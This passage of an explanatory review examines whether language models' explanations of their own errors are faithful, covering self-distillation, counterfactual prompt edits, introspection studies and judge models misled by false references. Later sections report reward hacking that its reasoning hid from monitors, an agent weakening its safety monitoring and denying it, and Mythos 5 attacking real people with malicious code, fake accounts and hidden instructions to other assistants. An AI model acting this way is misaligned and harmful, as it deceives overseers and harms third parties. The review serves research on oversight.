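One possible reason is that the teacher uses the reference to reach the right answer without working out what the student did wrong. On problems that the models had failed in all 12 attempts, Qiu and Agarwal found that the reference raised the teacher's accuracy from under 3% to 41–64%. When the teacher continued from a partial answer that ended in an error, it recovered in 75–89% of attempts with the reference and 49–66% without it. But when they asked the teacher whether a partial answer was correct so far, it flagged only 13–26% of those with errors, even with the reference in its prompt. They counted replies in the wrong format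 as failures, which explains some of the low score but not most of it.

The guidance also depends on which correct solution the teacher sees. In one example from *One Teacher, Many Views* (Saadi and Wang, 2026), the teacher's five most likely next tokens under one valid solution included only one of its five under another. This could happen even with the Natalia problem. "×" is a good token after "48" if the reference multiplies 48 by 1.5 to get 72, but a mistake if the reference halves 48 first.

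### Reasoning models that check themselves less

Learning from a teacher that has seen the reference can harm models that reason at length. In *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026) trained five such models with thinking mode on for both teacher and student. All five got worse at competition maths, by 0.8 to 6.4 percentage points. Qwen3-1.7B fell the most, from 37.2% to 30.8%.

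They then replaced its teacher with the larger Qwen3-8B. This teacher raised the student to 39.2% without a reference but lowered it to 35.0% with one. The student's rollouts had the same length limit in both cases, so the limit can't explain the difference.

Kaur and colleagues' explanation is that long reasoning depends on the model reconsidering, which it signals with words like "wait", "but" or "maybe", and a teacher that knows the answer has little need to reconsider. In one rollout that reached the right answer, the larger teacher with the reference gave a "but" a probability about 300,000 times lower than the student had. The student trained by this teacher wrote "wait" 2.5 times per 1,000 tokens, down from 3.9. Students trained by their own copies also wrote much shorter answers when the token limit allowed long ones. With a limit of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, where brevity helps, they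 did as well as or better than the models without this training.

Kaur and colleagues don't claim to have shown that losing these words caused the lower scores, and two later studies give reason to doubt that it did. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the teacher penalised such words both in answers written with thinking mode off, where training helped, and in long thinking answers, where training did harm. Relaxing the penalty barely changed how often students used the words. In *Steering the Teacher*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) saw Qwen3-4B's score drop from 59.4% to 52.5% while its rate of hesitation words stayed about the same (13.7 per 1,000 tokens before and 13.9 after).

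In that experiment, training also increased how often the student cited a reference it had never seen, with phrases such as "the example solution", from 13.6% of responses to 66.7%. A search for phrases like "in the example" probably also catches some innocent uses. This is an odd form of leakage, because the student has learned to appeal to a solution it doesn't have.

### Proposed remedies

Chen and colleagues' remedy is to alter the teacher's internal activations while it goes through the student's answer. They add one direction that makes reconsidering more likely and subtract another that makes citing the reference more likely. They compared this with Purified OPSD, an earlier method that subtracts the preferences the teacher gets from seeing the reference without the question. The scores are averages over three competitions:

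| Training | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.4% | 65.3% | 63.9% |
| Ordinary self-distillation | 52.5% | 58.9% | 60.6% |
| Purified OPSD | 59.4% | 64.2% | 62.5% |
| Altered teacher | 61.1% | 66.1% | 63.3% |

Both remedies undo most or all of the damage, and training with the altered teacher returns citations of the unseen reference to about their original rate. But none of these models is clearly better than it was before training. The largest gain, 1.7 points, is about 6 of 360 answers.

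A simpler remedy is to turn thinking mode off while the student writes its training answers. In Kaur and colleagues' test, Qwen3-4B scored 59.0% after training this way, compared with 59.1% before training and 53.2% after training with thinking on. Showing the teacher only the final answer also did less harm than showing it the full solution.

Tian, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *What Should a Self-Teacher See?*, tested hints less detailed than the full solution, using a thinking teacher and a student that answered directly. One hint named a method, one suggested how to look at the problem, and one gave only the problem's category. The best hint beat the full solution by 1.4 points for a 4-billion-parameter student and 1.6 points for an 8-billion-parameter student, but the smallest student did best with the full solution. The category alone, in about 18 tokens, beat the full solution by 1.2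 points for the 4-billion-parameter student. A hint that short can't convey much of the solution, so this result fits the evidence that the teacher's thinking mode produces most of the gain.

Saadi and Wang address the dependence on one particular solution. They hide different parts of the reference four times, record the teacher's probabilities each time and train the student towards the average:

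$$\hat{q}_t = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{k=1}^{4} \pi_0(\cdot \mid x, r_k, y_{<t})$$

where *r*ₖ is the *k*th partial copy. Switching to another valid reference then changed the teacher's guidance less on 80.4% of 500 problems, and students did better than with the full reference. All four copies still come from one solution, so the average can keep that solution's route even if it loses some of the wording.

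Qiu and Agarwal added verified corrections of errors to the training. Students learned to predict the corrections. Some versions scored slightly higher than ordinary self-distillation when they answered from the start, but none got better at recovering from an error in a partial answer. Larger amounts of correction sometimes lowered accuracy more broadly.

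## Does the explanation state the real cause of the error?

A reference can't show whether the explanation states the real cause, because the model hadn't seen the reference when it made the mistake. PaLM 2 doubled 48 in the Natalia problem because of something in the question, the model's weights or the randomness of sampling.

People also have trouble identifying the real reasons for their own choices. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) cites a 1977 study in which the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson asked people why they preferred one item to another. They gave plausible reasons, but later investigation showed that these were invented. A language model has learned from huge numbers of explanations like these, so it can write a convincing one whether or not it has any information about the cause of its error.

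### Changing the supposed cause

A counterfactual test, such as rewording "half as many" and sampling again, measures how much a behaviour *B* depends on a feature of the prompt. If *x* is the original prompt and *x*′ is an edited version without that feature, the effect is

$$\Delta = P(B \mid x) - P(B \mid x')$$

A large Δ means the feature matters. One answer per prompt isn't enough, because the behaviour might have changed by chance. The position paper *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that existing faithfulness tests are poorly suited to language models, partly because the same prompt can produce a different answer and explanation on each run.

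In the main example from Karvonen and colleagues, a prompt asked Gemma-3-27B, a Google model, to explain an animation script containing the function randomNum(max, min). The function picks a random whole number from 0 to max − 1 and adds min, so randomNum(10, 2) returns a number from 2 to 11. Gemma wrongly gave the range as 2 to 9.

The fault is easy to describe (the upper limit should be 11), but it has at least two plausible causes. Gemma might have skipped adding the 2 to the upper limit, or it might have treated the names "max" and "min" as the limits of the range. Both would produce "2 to 9". If Gemma had only skipped the addition, the names shouldn't matter, so the researchers renamed the parameters *a* and *b*. Gemma misstated the range in 26 of 30 responses to the original prompt and in 1 of 30 after the change, which makes Δ about 0.83.

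Further edits gave a more detailed picture:

| Parameter names | Other change to the prompt | Responses with the wrong range |
|---|---|---|
| max, min | None | 87% |
| a, b | None | 3% |
| a, min | None | 17% |
| max, offset | None | 7% |
| upper, lower | None | 57% |
| range, offset | None | 20% |
| max, min | The rest of the script removed | 93% |
| max, min | A comment explaining what each parameter does | 73% |
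| max, min | A request to find bugs | 43% |

Neither name has much effect by itself, but together they cause the error most of the time. The rest of the script makes no clear difference.

The table also shows that asking Gemma for bugs halved its error rate, whether by removing a reluctance to point them out or by making Gemma check more carefully. The written report on this case treats the reluctance explanation as refuted because 43% of the responses were still wrong when the prompt asked for bugs, but reluctance could still explain the errors that the request eliminated.

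A test like this can only find causes in the prompt. It doesn't reveal what the network computed or which training data made Gemma sensitive to these names, and Karvonen and colleagues exclude both from their definition of an explanation. And if a model doubles 48 by chance in one response out of 30, no edit to the question can make the doubling much rarer.

### Investigating thousands of behaviours

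The randomNum case came from an automated pipeline called CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), which works as follows:

1. The model under study answers tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations between people and chatbots, 30 times each.
2. Another model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, reads the responses and picks out unexpected behaviour.
3. An agent runs 5–15 experiments on each case. In each one it edits the prompt, samples new responses and measures how often the behaviour occurs.
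4. A judge model scores how well the experiments support the resulting explanation.

An investigation costs one or two dollars with Opus and less than a tenth of that with a cheaper model. The pipeline doesn't need a reference, and many of the behaviours it finds aren't errors. In one case, a model turned a light comedy into a story of psychological decline because the prompt contained the phrase "I'm hooked on being accepted".

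Each investigation produces a written explanation and a set of measured results. Karvonen and colleagues score everything by the measured results rather than the explanations, since many explanations probably get something wrong or leave out an important cause. A claim that some edit matters counts as true if the edit changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if the change was at most 15 points. They leave out cases in between, which makes sense because, with 30 responses per prompt, chance alone can easily shift the difference by 20 points.

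The researchers also found models giving wrong reasons for their choices in ordinary use. Qwen3-8B had to pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It picked *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 responses, and wrote in its reasoning that the show had been a big hit. But the show was also first in the list. When the researchers moved it to the end, Qwen picked it only 4 times out of 30, about as often as a random choice would, so the show's popularity seems to have had little to do with it. Qwen made no mistake here, but a model explaining a mistake can likewise give a sensible reason when the real cause is something nobody would think to mention, such as the order of a list.

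Looking inside the model didn't help either. Karvonen and colleagues gave an agent three tools that read a model's internal activations, and asked it to predict which edits would matter. Its predictions were no better than those of an agent that had only read the conversation. One tool describes activations in ordinary language. Its descriptions often mentioned both the relevant feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but explicitly linked them as cause and effect for only 3 of 479 edits that did matter.

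### Learning to predict and learning to explain

The measured results can also serve as training data. Karvonen and colleagues trained a model to read one of its own conversations and answer a yes-or-no question about it, such as whether its description of randomNum would change if someone renamed the parameters. They did this with Qwen3-8B, using investigations by Opus, and with the much larger Qwen3.5-397B, which investigated itself. Any improvement in the larger model therefore couldn't come from a stronger model.

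Both models got much better at predicting the effects of edits in new investigations, including some that used conversations from a different source. They roughly matched Claude Opus 4.8, which had read the same conversations but had no special training.

The training also helped with a kind of test that it didn't include. In this test, a user describes a dispute from an internet forum, adds their own opinion, and asks the model who was in the wrong. The researchers had already measured which of the model's verdicts depended on the user's opinion. Before training, Qwen3-8B always answered that its verdict would change without the opinion. After training, it gave this answer for 82% of the verdicts that did depend on the opinion and only 9% of those that didn't.

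In a separate experiment, they trained the models to write full explanations. Then they asked why the model had reached its verdict, and checked whether the reply blamed the user's opinion:

| Who explained the verdict? | Blamed the opinion when it had mattered | Blamed it when it hadn't |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 1% | 1% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on explanations | 84% | 82% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, untrained | 0% | 0% |
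| Qwen3.5-397B, trained on explanations | 61% | 31% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, explaining either model's verdict | 100% | 100% |

The small model went from never mentioning the opinion to nearly always giving it as the cause of the error, with no sign that it could distinguish the cases where the opinion had mattered. The cases in the middle column alone would have suggested that the training worked. The large model did learn something. Its accuracy across this test and a similar multiple-choice test rose from 59% to 68%, slightly above Opus at 64%.

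Qwen3-8B could learn to answer yes-or-no questions about whether a given cause had mattered, but not to choose the right cause when asked an open question. This difference matters for error explanations because researchers nearly always use open questions to collect them.

Karvonen and colleagues also tested whether the explanations help a reader predict the model's behaviour. Five other models, called simulators, read a conversation with or without the model's explanation and predicted which edits would change the behaviour. The untrained models' explanations didn't help any simulator. The trained models' explanations helped the weaker simulators but made the stronger ones less accurate. Strong simulators already predict quite well from the conversation, so explanations that confidently name specific edits, and are often wrong about them, are more likely to lower their accuracy.

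These two tests may be too harsh, because an explanation can be correct without covering the particular edit that the simulator has to judge. When the researchers looked only at behaviours with one clear trigger, all the trained models mentioned that trigger more often than they had before training. However, the same pipeline had produced both the training data and the answers for this test.

### Explaining a mistake after learning the truth

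Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, gave six models a task much closer to explaining a wrong answer against a reference. Three students aged 17, 28 and 45 had answered "What is happiness? Are you happy?" by hand. The 17-year-old's answer was formal and cautious, and the 45-year-old's was about hockey tickets. The models had to match each answer to an age and gender and state their confidence. In 603 sessions, Lee then told the model each writer's real age and gender and asked what had led it to its choices, right or wrong.

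Lee counted the explanations that contained a word beginning with "stereotyp". The accuracy and confidence figures below come from sessions in which the model received no information about where the texts came from:

| Model | Accuracy (guessing gives 33%) | Average confidence | Explanations that mention stereotypes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 67% | 18 of 96 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 87% | 10 of 52 |
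| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 64% | 16 of 114 |
| Grok 4.5 | 35% | 73% | 5 of 113 |
| GPT-4o | 25% | 86% | 2 of 114 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | 88% | 68 of 114 |

DeepSeek V4 wrote the most self-critical explanations and was also the least accurate and most confident model. Lee concludes that such explanations are better understood as plausible text than as a record of how the model reached its judgments.

The word counts are weak support for this. They don't separate sentences in which a model blames itself from other uses of the same words, and no human raters checked them. A model that makes more mistakes also has more to criticise. But GPT-4o was almost exactly as inaccurate and overconfident as DeepSeek and mentioned stereotypes only twice, so the large difference between them may be mostly one of style. DeepSeek also began 108 of its 114 explanations by thanking the user.

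A model can be prejudiced, and its explanation of an error can correctly cite that prejudice. DeepSeek attributed the 17-year-old's formal answer to an adult in 38 of 42 sessions, as we would expect if it relied on a stereotype, so its errors aren't evidence that its explanation was false. However, anyone who saw DeepSeek's choices beside the true ages could have written the same explanation, so it isn't evidence of self-knowledge.

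Some of DeepSeek's claims were specific enough to test. For example, it said it took enthusiasm for sport and a grammatical slip as signs of youth. A researcher could correct the grammar, or replace the hockey tickets with opera tickets, and see whether DeepSeek still attributed the answer to the teenager. Lee varied the instructions and the stated source of the texts, but not the texts themselves. Three texts are also too few to show how common any of this is.

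An older experiment did change the errors themselves. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Good Prompt Optimizers?*, had GPT-4 read another model's mistakes, explain what was wrong, and rewrite the prompt to prevent them. For comparison, they flipped the other model's answers, so GPT-4 had to explain mistakes that model had never made.

When the other model was Llama-2-70B, the rewritten prompts worked about as well on three of the four tasks and only slightly worse on the fourth. GPT-4 also tended to write similar feedback whatever the errors were. An explanation that would have been much the same for a different error can hardly state the cause of this one. The prompt scores are weaker evidence than the repeated feedback, because rewording the prompt at random and keeping the best versions often worked as well as using GPT-4's feedback. GPT-4 is an old model, and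 it wasn't explaining its own errors.

### Evidence that self-explanations are informative

The best results for self-explanations cover both right and wrong answers. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on yes-or-no questions about short profiles, such as whether a patient has heart disease or an employee will soon leave a company. Each model gave an answer and an explanation. Other models then predicted its answer for a profile that differed in one or two details, with and without the explanation.

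The researchers measured how many of the wrong predictions the explanation corrected, after subtracting any new mistakes it caused. If *A* is the accuracy of the predictions, the measure is

$$\text{gain} = \frac{A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}}{1 - A_{\text{without}}}$$

If explanations raise accuracy from 80% to 85%, for instance, the gain is 5/20, or 25%. The gain ranged from 11% to 37% across all 18 models. Even a perfect explanation couldn't reach 100%, because the models sometimes answer the same question differently. For one of the two models that the researchers checked, the limit was about 78%.

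Between 5% and 15% of the explanations, depending on the model, were so misleading that every predictor got the answer wrong. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should continue and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, and explained that it wouldn't take active measures when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

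These findings seem to conflict with those of Karvonen and colleagues, who suggest that the different tasks may explain the conflict. Answers to questions about profiles have few possible causes, and a sensible one, such as the patient's age, is often the real one, while CHIVE selects surprising behaviour. Mistakes are often surprising in the same way, so explanations of them may be less reliable than the gains for ordinary answers suggest.

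A training experiment supports the same conclusion. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, rewarded models for written reasoning that let a simulator predict their answers to changed versions of a question. Some changes removed a planted cue, such as a statement that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A. The reasoning had to admit the cue's influence if the cue had changed the answer, and mention no influence if it hadn't.

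The simulator's score rose by 35 points for planted cues but by only 2 for more general changes, such as asking the same question about a different object. Models trained on cues in favour of an answer also didn't get better at reporting the influence of cues against one. The models may have learned to report a few familiar kinds of influence rather than whatever influences them. That may not help them explain an ordinary mistake, like doubling 48, which has no planted cue.

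A third kind of test has the model carry out its own counterfactual edit. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) had ten models classify a text, such as a film review, as positive or negative. Each model then tried to reverse its verdict by changing as few words as possible, and classified the edited text. An edit succeeded if the verdict changed.

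The success rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. On film reviews, it rose from 4% for a Llama model with 1 billion parameters to 89% for one with 70 billion. In another version, the model first listed the words responsible for its verdict and then edited only those. This brought the edits closer to the words that people had marked as important, but it didn't consistently raise the success rate.

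A model can also succeed in this test without self-knowledge. Changing "dull" to "engaging" makes a review more positive for nearly any reader, so a model can reverse its own verdict using only general information about how film reviews are worded. To test for self-knowledge, researchers would have to check whether the model's edits reverse its verdicts more often than another model's edits reverse those same verdicts.

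### Does a model know itself better than an outsider does?

Researchers say a model has privileged access to a fact about itself if it can report the fact using internal information that isn't available to an outside observer. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of knowing that you are hungry without having to watch your own behaviour.

A correct report isn't enough to prove that the explanation states the real cause. *In-Context Neurofeedback* describes an experiment in which a model wrote a sentence and then correctly reported its sampling temperature, the setting that controls how random its output is. But when asked for a "crazy" sentence, the model usually reported a high temperature whatever the real setting was. Another model that read the same prompt and sentence could estimate the temperature equally well.

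The usual test therefore trains two models on the same data to predict the behaviour of one of them. If both have learned all they can from the data, any advantage for the model predicting itself should come from information inside it.

Karvonen and colleagues ran this test with Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, using about 24,000 CHIVE claims for each. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own, so the researchers found no sign of privileged access. This result is also the most relevant to mistakes, because CHIVE's cases include many of them.

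Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, got the opposite result with nearly the same pair of models. They trained both to predict how Qwen3-8B's answers would change in two kinds of experiment. One removed a hint from a multiple-choice question. The other replaced some of Qwen's internal activations with activations from a different sentence. The table gives the share of predictions that were exactly right:

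| Model making the predictions about Qwen3-8B | Hint removed | Activations replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 83.4% | 64.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 58.1% | 54.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 8.9% | 5.0% |

A 25-point advantage is hard to dismiss. Karvonen and colleagues aren't sure why their results differ, but they suggest that the advantage may be fragile, or that it appears only after a model has learned the general patterns in the data, which takes much longer with thousands of different behaviours than with one kind of hint. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, also describes the evidence for privileged access as mixed.

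The row for untrained Qwen matters more for most uses of error explanations, because researchers normally ask a model about its mistakes without training it to answer such questions. Untrained Qwen was nearly always wrong about its own behaviour, mainly because it rarely predicted any change when the hint was removed.

An advantage in this test may also come from similarity between models rather than from self-knowledge. In a third experiment, Li and colleagues trained models to describe what internal features of Llama-3.1-8B respond to. A judge gave Llama-3.1-8B a score of 76.2 for describing its own features and Qwen3-8B a score of 70.3. But the older, closely related Llama-3-8B did just as well as Llama-3.1-8B, scoring 77.0. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) cites an earlier study of grammar judgments in which similarity between models explained most of the apparent advantage.

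Mayne and colleagues tested privileged access by replacing a model's explanation with one from a model of another family that had given the same answer. The model's own explanations were more useful for all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points of gain. This advantage may reflect real self-knowledge, although models that reason before answering could also have drawn on their private reasoning. The other models' explanations still provided about nine tenths of the benefit, so most of what made the explanations useful was something another model could work out from the question and the answer.

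Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, offer some of the best evidence that explanations can depend on the process that produces the answer. They trained Qwen3-8B to state how its answers would change if a hint or some other part of the prompt were missing. The training data described the original model, but training gradually changed the model's behaviour, so the data became slightly out of date. A model that only imitated its training data would keep describing the original model.

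The trained model described its new behaviour better than its old behaviour. When the two differed, its explanation matched the new behaviour in 63–82% of cases, depending on the task. The researchers got this result when they added a penalty that kept the model's behaviour close to the original, but without the penalty, the explanations matched the old behaviour better.

They also replaced activations at many places in the network and measured the effects on the answer and on the explanation separately. Replacements that changed the answer tended to change the explanation too, with a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.53 for the model trained without the penalty. The answer and the explanation seem to rely on much of the same computation. Karvonen and colleagues tried a similar penalty, but it didn't improve their model's predictions about CHIVE cases.

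Training a model on correct reports doesn't guarantee that its reports will depend on the internal state they describe. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) found, in a simple controlled task, that ordinary fine-tuning can teach a model to produce the right report without using that state. Changing the state during training fixed the problem.

The experiments by Guo and colleagues depend on asking about the mistake at the end of the original conversation, which many error-explanation prompts don't do. Because a language model processes text from left to right, a question added at the end leaves the model's activations for everything before it the same as when it wrote the answer. A prompt that presents the answer as a student's work, like the one by Yang and colleagues, puts new text before the answer and changes those activations. This might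 weaken any privileged access the model has to the cause of its error. Researchers could check by asking for causes both ways and testing the replies with edits to the original question.

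## What are the risks of relying on a model's own account?

A false error explanation becomes harmful when developers train a model on it, reward the model for writing similar explanations, or use it to decide whether the model is safe.

### A false reference can lead to an invented fault

If the model's answer is right and the reference is wrong, an accurate explanation would identify the reference as the problem. PaLM 2 didn't do this for the Cimarron meridian, and it invented faults in true statements about robots and shoes. Those are single cases from an old model. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested something similar on a large scale by giving 13 judge models false references.

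They took questions with known answers and replaced the references. Some replacements were random answers of the same type. For a question about the best goalkeeper, for example, the reference changed from Gianluigi Buffon to Joyce John II, who isn't a footballer. Other replacements were plausible, such as Jens Lehmann, another goalkeeper. The judge then graded two answers against each false reference, one that matched it and one that gave the true answer. Its instructions were to grade by the reference, so it should have accepted the first and rejected the second. These are the scores on SciQ, a set of science questions:

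| Judge | Random false reference | Plausible false reference |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 36.2% | 78.8% |
| GPT-4o | 49.8% | 77.1% |
| Qwen3-30B | 49.3% | 72.6% |
| Qwen3-30B, thinking mode | 85.2% | 95.7% |
| GPT-5 | 95.3% | 98.1% |

With true references, all of these judges scored above 91%. Lee and colleagues treat the lower scores as failures, because a judge should grade by the reference it receives. For error explanations, the high scores are more worrying. GPT-5's 95.3% is an average over equal numbers of true and false answers, so GPT-5 must have marked at least 90.6% of the true answers as wrong. It was following instructions, but a prompt for an error explanation usually gives the reference the same authority. After marking a true answer wrong, the model would then have to describe a fault that doesn't exist.

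GPT-4o's lower score isn't much more reassuring. The judges lost most of their points by rejecting answers that matched the false reference. If GPT-4o did the same on SciQ, it still marked at least half of the true answers as wrong. Its knowledge of science led it to reject false answers more often than to accept true ones.

Judges followed false references more readily when they did not already strongly favor an answer, for instance on facts that change quickly. Those are also the questions for which a model most needs a reference. On SciQ, when GPT-4o was asked to reason step by step, the drop in score caused by random false references grew from 48.7 to 66.2 points, while the drop caused by plausible ones shrank from 22.0 to 17.8. Reasoning before explaining may therefore make a model better at noticing an absurd reference but worse at noticing a subtly wrong one.

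The results for the judges cover only their verdicts. A model that marks a true answer as wrong might accurately explain that the answer doesn't match the reference, or it might invent a fault. To test this, researchers could pair answers they know to be right with plausible false references and count how often the model invents a fault. The count would depend on how plausible the false references were, as the judges' verdicts did.

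Even a correct reference can mislead when a question has many good answers. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) tested a judge on summaries of articles. When the judge received a reference summary instead of the article, it scored 0.552, slightly below the 0.565 it scored with neither. Its main error was marking correct sentences as wrong. On questions with one right answer, the reference raised the judge's score from 0.645 to 0.919, though part of this gain is automatic because a right answer repeats the reference. This is consistent with the study by Chirkova and colleagues, in which GPT-4o explained answers to lifestyle questions poorly.

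One possible remedy is to have the model answer the question again before it sees the reference, and to flag any disagreement. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) tested a related idea, in which a judge uses its own answer as the reference. The judge got better at recognising wrong answers when its answer was right, but its judgments got worse when its answer was wrong. In the error-explanation task, the model's answer disagrees with the reference by definition, so the model's opinion can't settle which is wrong. A person or a different model has to check, and a different model may have learned the same mistake.

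### Rewarding an account for how it sounds

Developers could also use reinforcement learning to improve explanations, with a judge model's ratings as the reward. Training would then encourage explanations that the judge rates highly, which may not be the accurate ones.

Suppose 60% of a model's explanations are right and the judge accepts 90% of those. It also accepts 10% of wrong explanations that are vague and 60% of wrong ones that are specific and fluent. If all the wrong explanations are vague at first, the judge accepts 58% of the total. If training then makes every wrong explanation specific and fluent without correcting any, the judge accepts 78%. Training seems to have worked very well, but still only 60% of the explanations are right, and the share of accepted explanations that are right has fallen from 93% to 69%.

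Replacing the judge with people may not solve this. *From Plausible to Actionable* cites two studies in which people often found a model's explanations persuasive even when its answer was wrong. Another study it cites calls this "adversarial helpfulness". Expert raters should do better, though rating by hand is slow. A doctor, for example, can notice bad reasoning behind medical terms that would impress other readers.

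There is better evidence about the reasoning that models write while they work. Developers use this reasoning to detect reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score through a shortcut instead of doing the task properly. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues had GPT-4o read the reasoning that o3-mini, a more capable OpenAI model, wrote while coding. GPT-4o could detect reward hacking this way, and reading the reasoning can work far better than checking only the model's actions and outputs. But this method depends on the model continuing to write about its shortcuts.

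Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe an accident at Google that made a model write less about taking shortcuts. In a small training run that was not part of any production model, a penalty for taking shortcuts also affected the model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the details, in a passage that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

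| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Features of the solutions associated with reward hacking | Up 26% |
| Words about hacking in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Share of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

Anyone who counted only the hacks the model mentioned would have concluded that hacking was declining. Suppose the model hacked 100 times at the start, and the 26% increase in suspicious features means it hacked 126 times at the end. Silent hacks would then have risen from about 11 to 46, while open ones fell from 89 to 80.

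In a comparable run where the penalty no longer took the reasoning into account, the model wrote about hacking roughly as often at the end as at the start. This is fairly good evidence that the penalty caused the change. It doesn't directly test error explanations, because the model wrote this text during the task and the penalty discouraged certain content instead of rewarding plausibility. But a judge could easily apply similar pressure to an explanation. If it scores "I misread 'half as many'" higher than "I guessed", the model will learn to write the first, whatever the real cause was.

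Written reasoning can become misleading even without a penalty on its content. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes reinforcement learning experiments in which open models learned to hack. When the researchers added a penalty for moving too far from the original model's predictions, the model still learned to hack, but its reasoning described a genuine attempt to solve the problem. This may be because the original model rarely writes about cheating, so admitting the hack would incur a larger penalty than describing an honest attempt. But a similar penalty made self-descriptions more accurate in the experiments by Guo and colleagues.

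The simplest remedy is to avoid rewarding or penalising text that developers want to use as evidence. Google cites its accident as an example of why it doesn't penalise what models write in their reasoning. For error explanations, developers could reward the fault description, which they can check, and leave the causal claim out of the score. This protects the causal claim only partly, because the same model writes both, and habits it learns in one may spread to the other.

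Developers could also use counterfactual tests to score causal claims, instead of judging them by how they sound. Hase and Potts did this for written reasoning, but most of the improvement was in reporting the kinds of planted cues used in training. Such tests can only reward a model for reporting causes that someone has thought to vary.

### Blind spots over several rounds of training

A developer can repeat the procedure, collecting the model's new errors after each round of training and having it explain them. Each round tends to remove the errors the model can explain correctly, so a growing share of the remaining errors are ones it can't.

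Suppose a model makes 100 errors on a test and can explain 70 of them correctly. Each round of training fixes half of what remains of those 70, but none of the 30 errors that the model explains incorrectly.

| Rounds of training | Errors it can explain | Errors it can't explain | Share of explanations that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 30 | 30% |
| 1 | 35 | 30 | 46% |
| 2 | 17.5 | 30 | 63% |
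| 3 | 8.75 | 30 | 77% |

The model now makes about 39 errors instead of 100, but more than three quarters of the explanations for the next round would be wrong, and training on them could start to do harm. A filter that removed 30% of the explanations at the start would have to remove most of them by the end.

Experiments with a single round show some signs of such blind spots. DeepSeek-R1 was worse at finding errors in its own solutions than in other models' solutions, and the Qwen model that Wu and colleagues trained on inserted errors sometimes repeated its own wrong step when trying to correct it.

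Repeated filtering can also narrow the range of a model's answers. Suppose a model uses algebra in 60% of its corrections and a diagram in 40%, and a filter passes 90% of the algebra and 60% of the diagrams. The odds of algebra start at 60/40 = 1.5. If training reproduces the mixture that passes the filter, each round multiplies these odds by 90/60, which is also 1.5. After four rounds:

$$1.5 \times 1.5^4 \approx 7.6$$

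The model now uses algebra 88% of the time. That doesn't matter if algebra works on every problem, but some problems may be much easier with a diagram, and the model would rarely try one.

Most of the fine-tuning methods described earlier use only one round of explanations, so we can't tell from their results how large either effect is in practice. STaR repeats its training, restarting from the original model each time. This prevents changes to the weights from accumulating, but the latest model still writes the training text for the next one, so its blind spots and habits can be passed on.

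Another precaution is to keep some of the original errors out of training and have people check the model's explanations of them after each round. If the model makes fewer errors but a growing share of its explanations is wrong, some explanations should come from a stronger model or a person, though that text will be less on-policy.

### When a model explains its misconduct

Developers also ask models to explain conduct more serious than a wrong answer. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that one of its agents had weakened its own safety monitoring and then falsely denied it. In a case like this, a log of the agent's actions serves as the reference. Developers can use it to check the agent's denial or description of what it did, but the log doesn't show why the agent did it.

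The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has tested one such reason in detail. In July 2026 it gave Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, a hacking exercise that required retrieving a piece of data from a simulated network. The model also had access to the real internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations.

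In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project. It then created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting the code, and tried to trick other AI coding assistants with hidden instructions. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

Mythos 5 referred to its targets as "personas", as if they were part of the exercise. This suggests an innocent explanation, that it attacked because it mistook real people for simulated ones. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this explanation by changing the supposed cause and rerunning the scenario.

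Software for long tasks regularly replaces the model's earlier work with a summary, so that everything fits in the prompt. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the exercise. In some runs they let Mythos 5 continue, with another system simulating the internet so that nobody could be harmed. In others they asked it directly about the maintainer and the scope of the exercise.

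With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But even with 16 additions, it went on to attack in every run, so Δ in the previous section's formula was about zero. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

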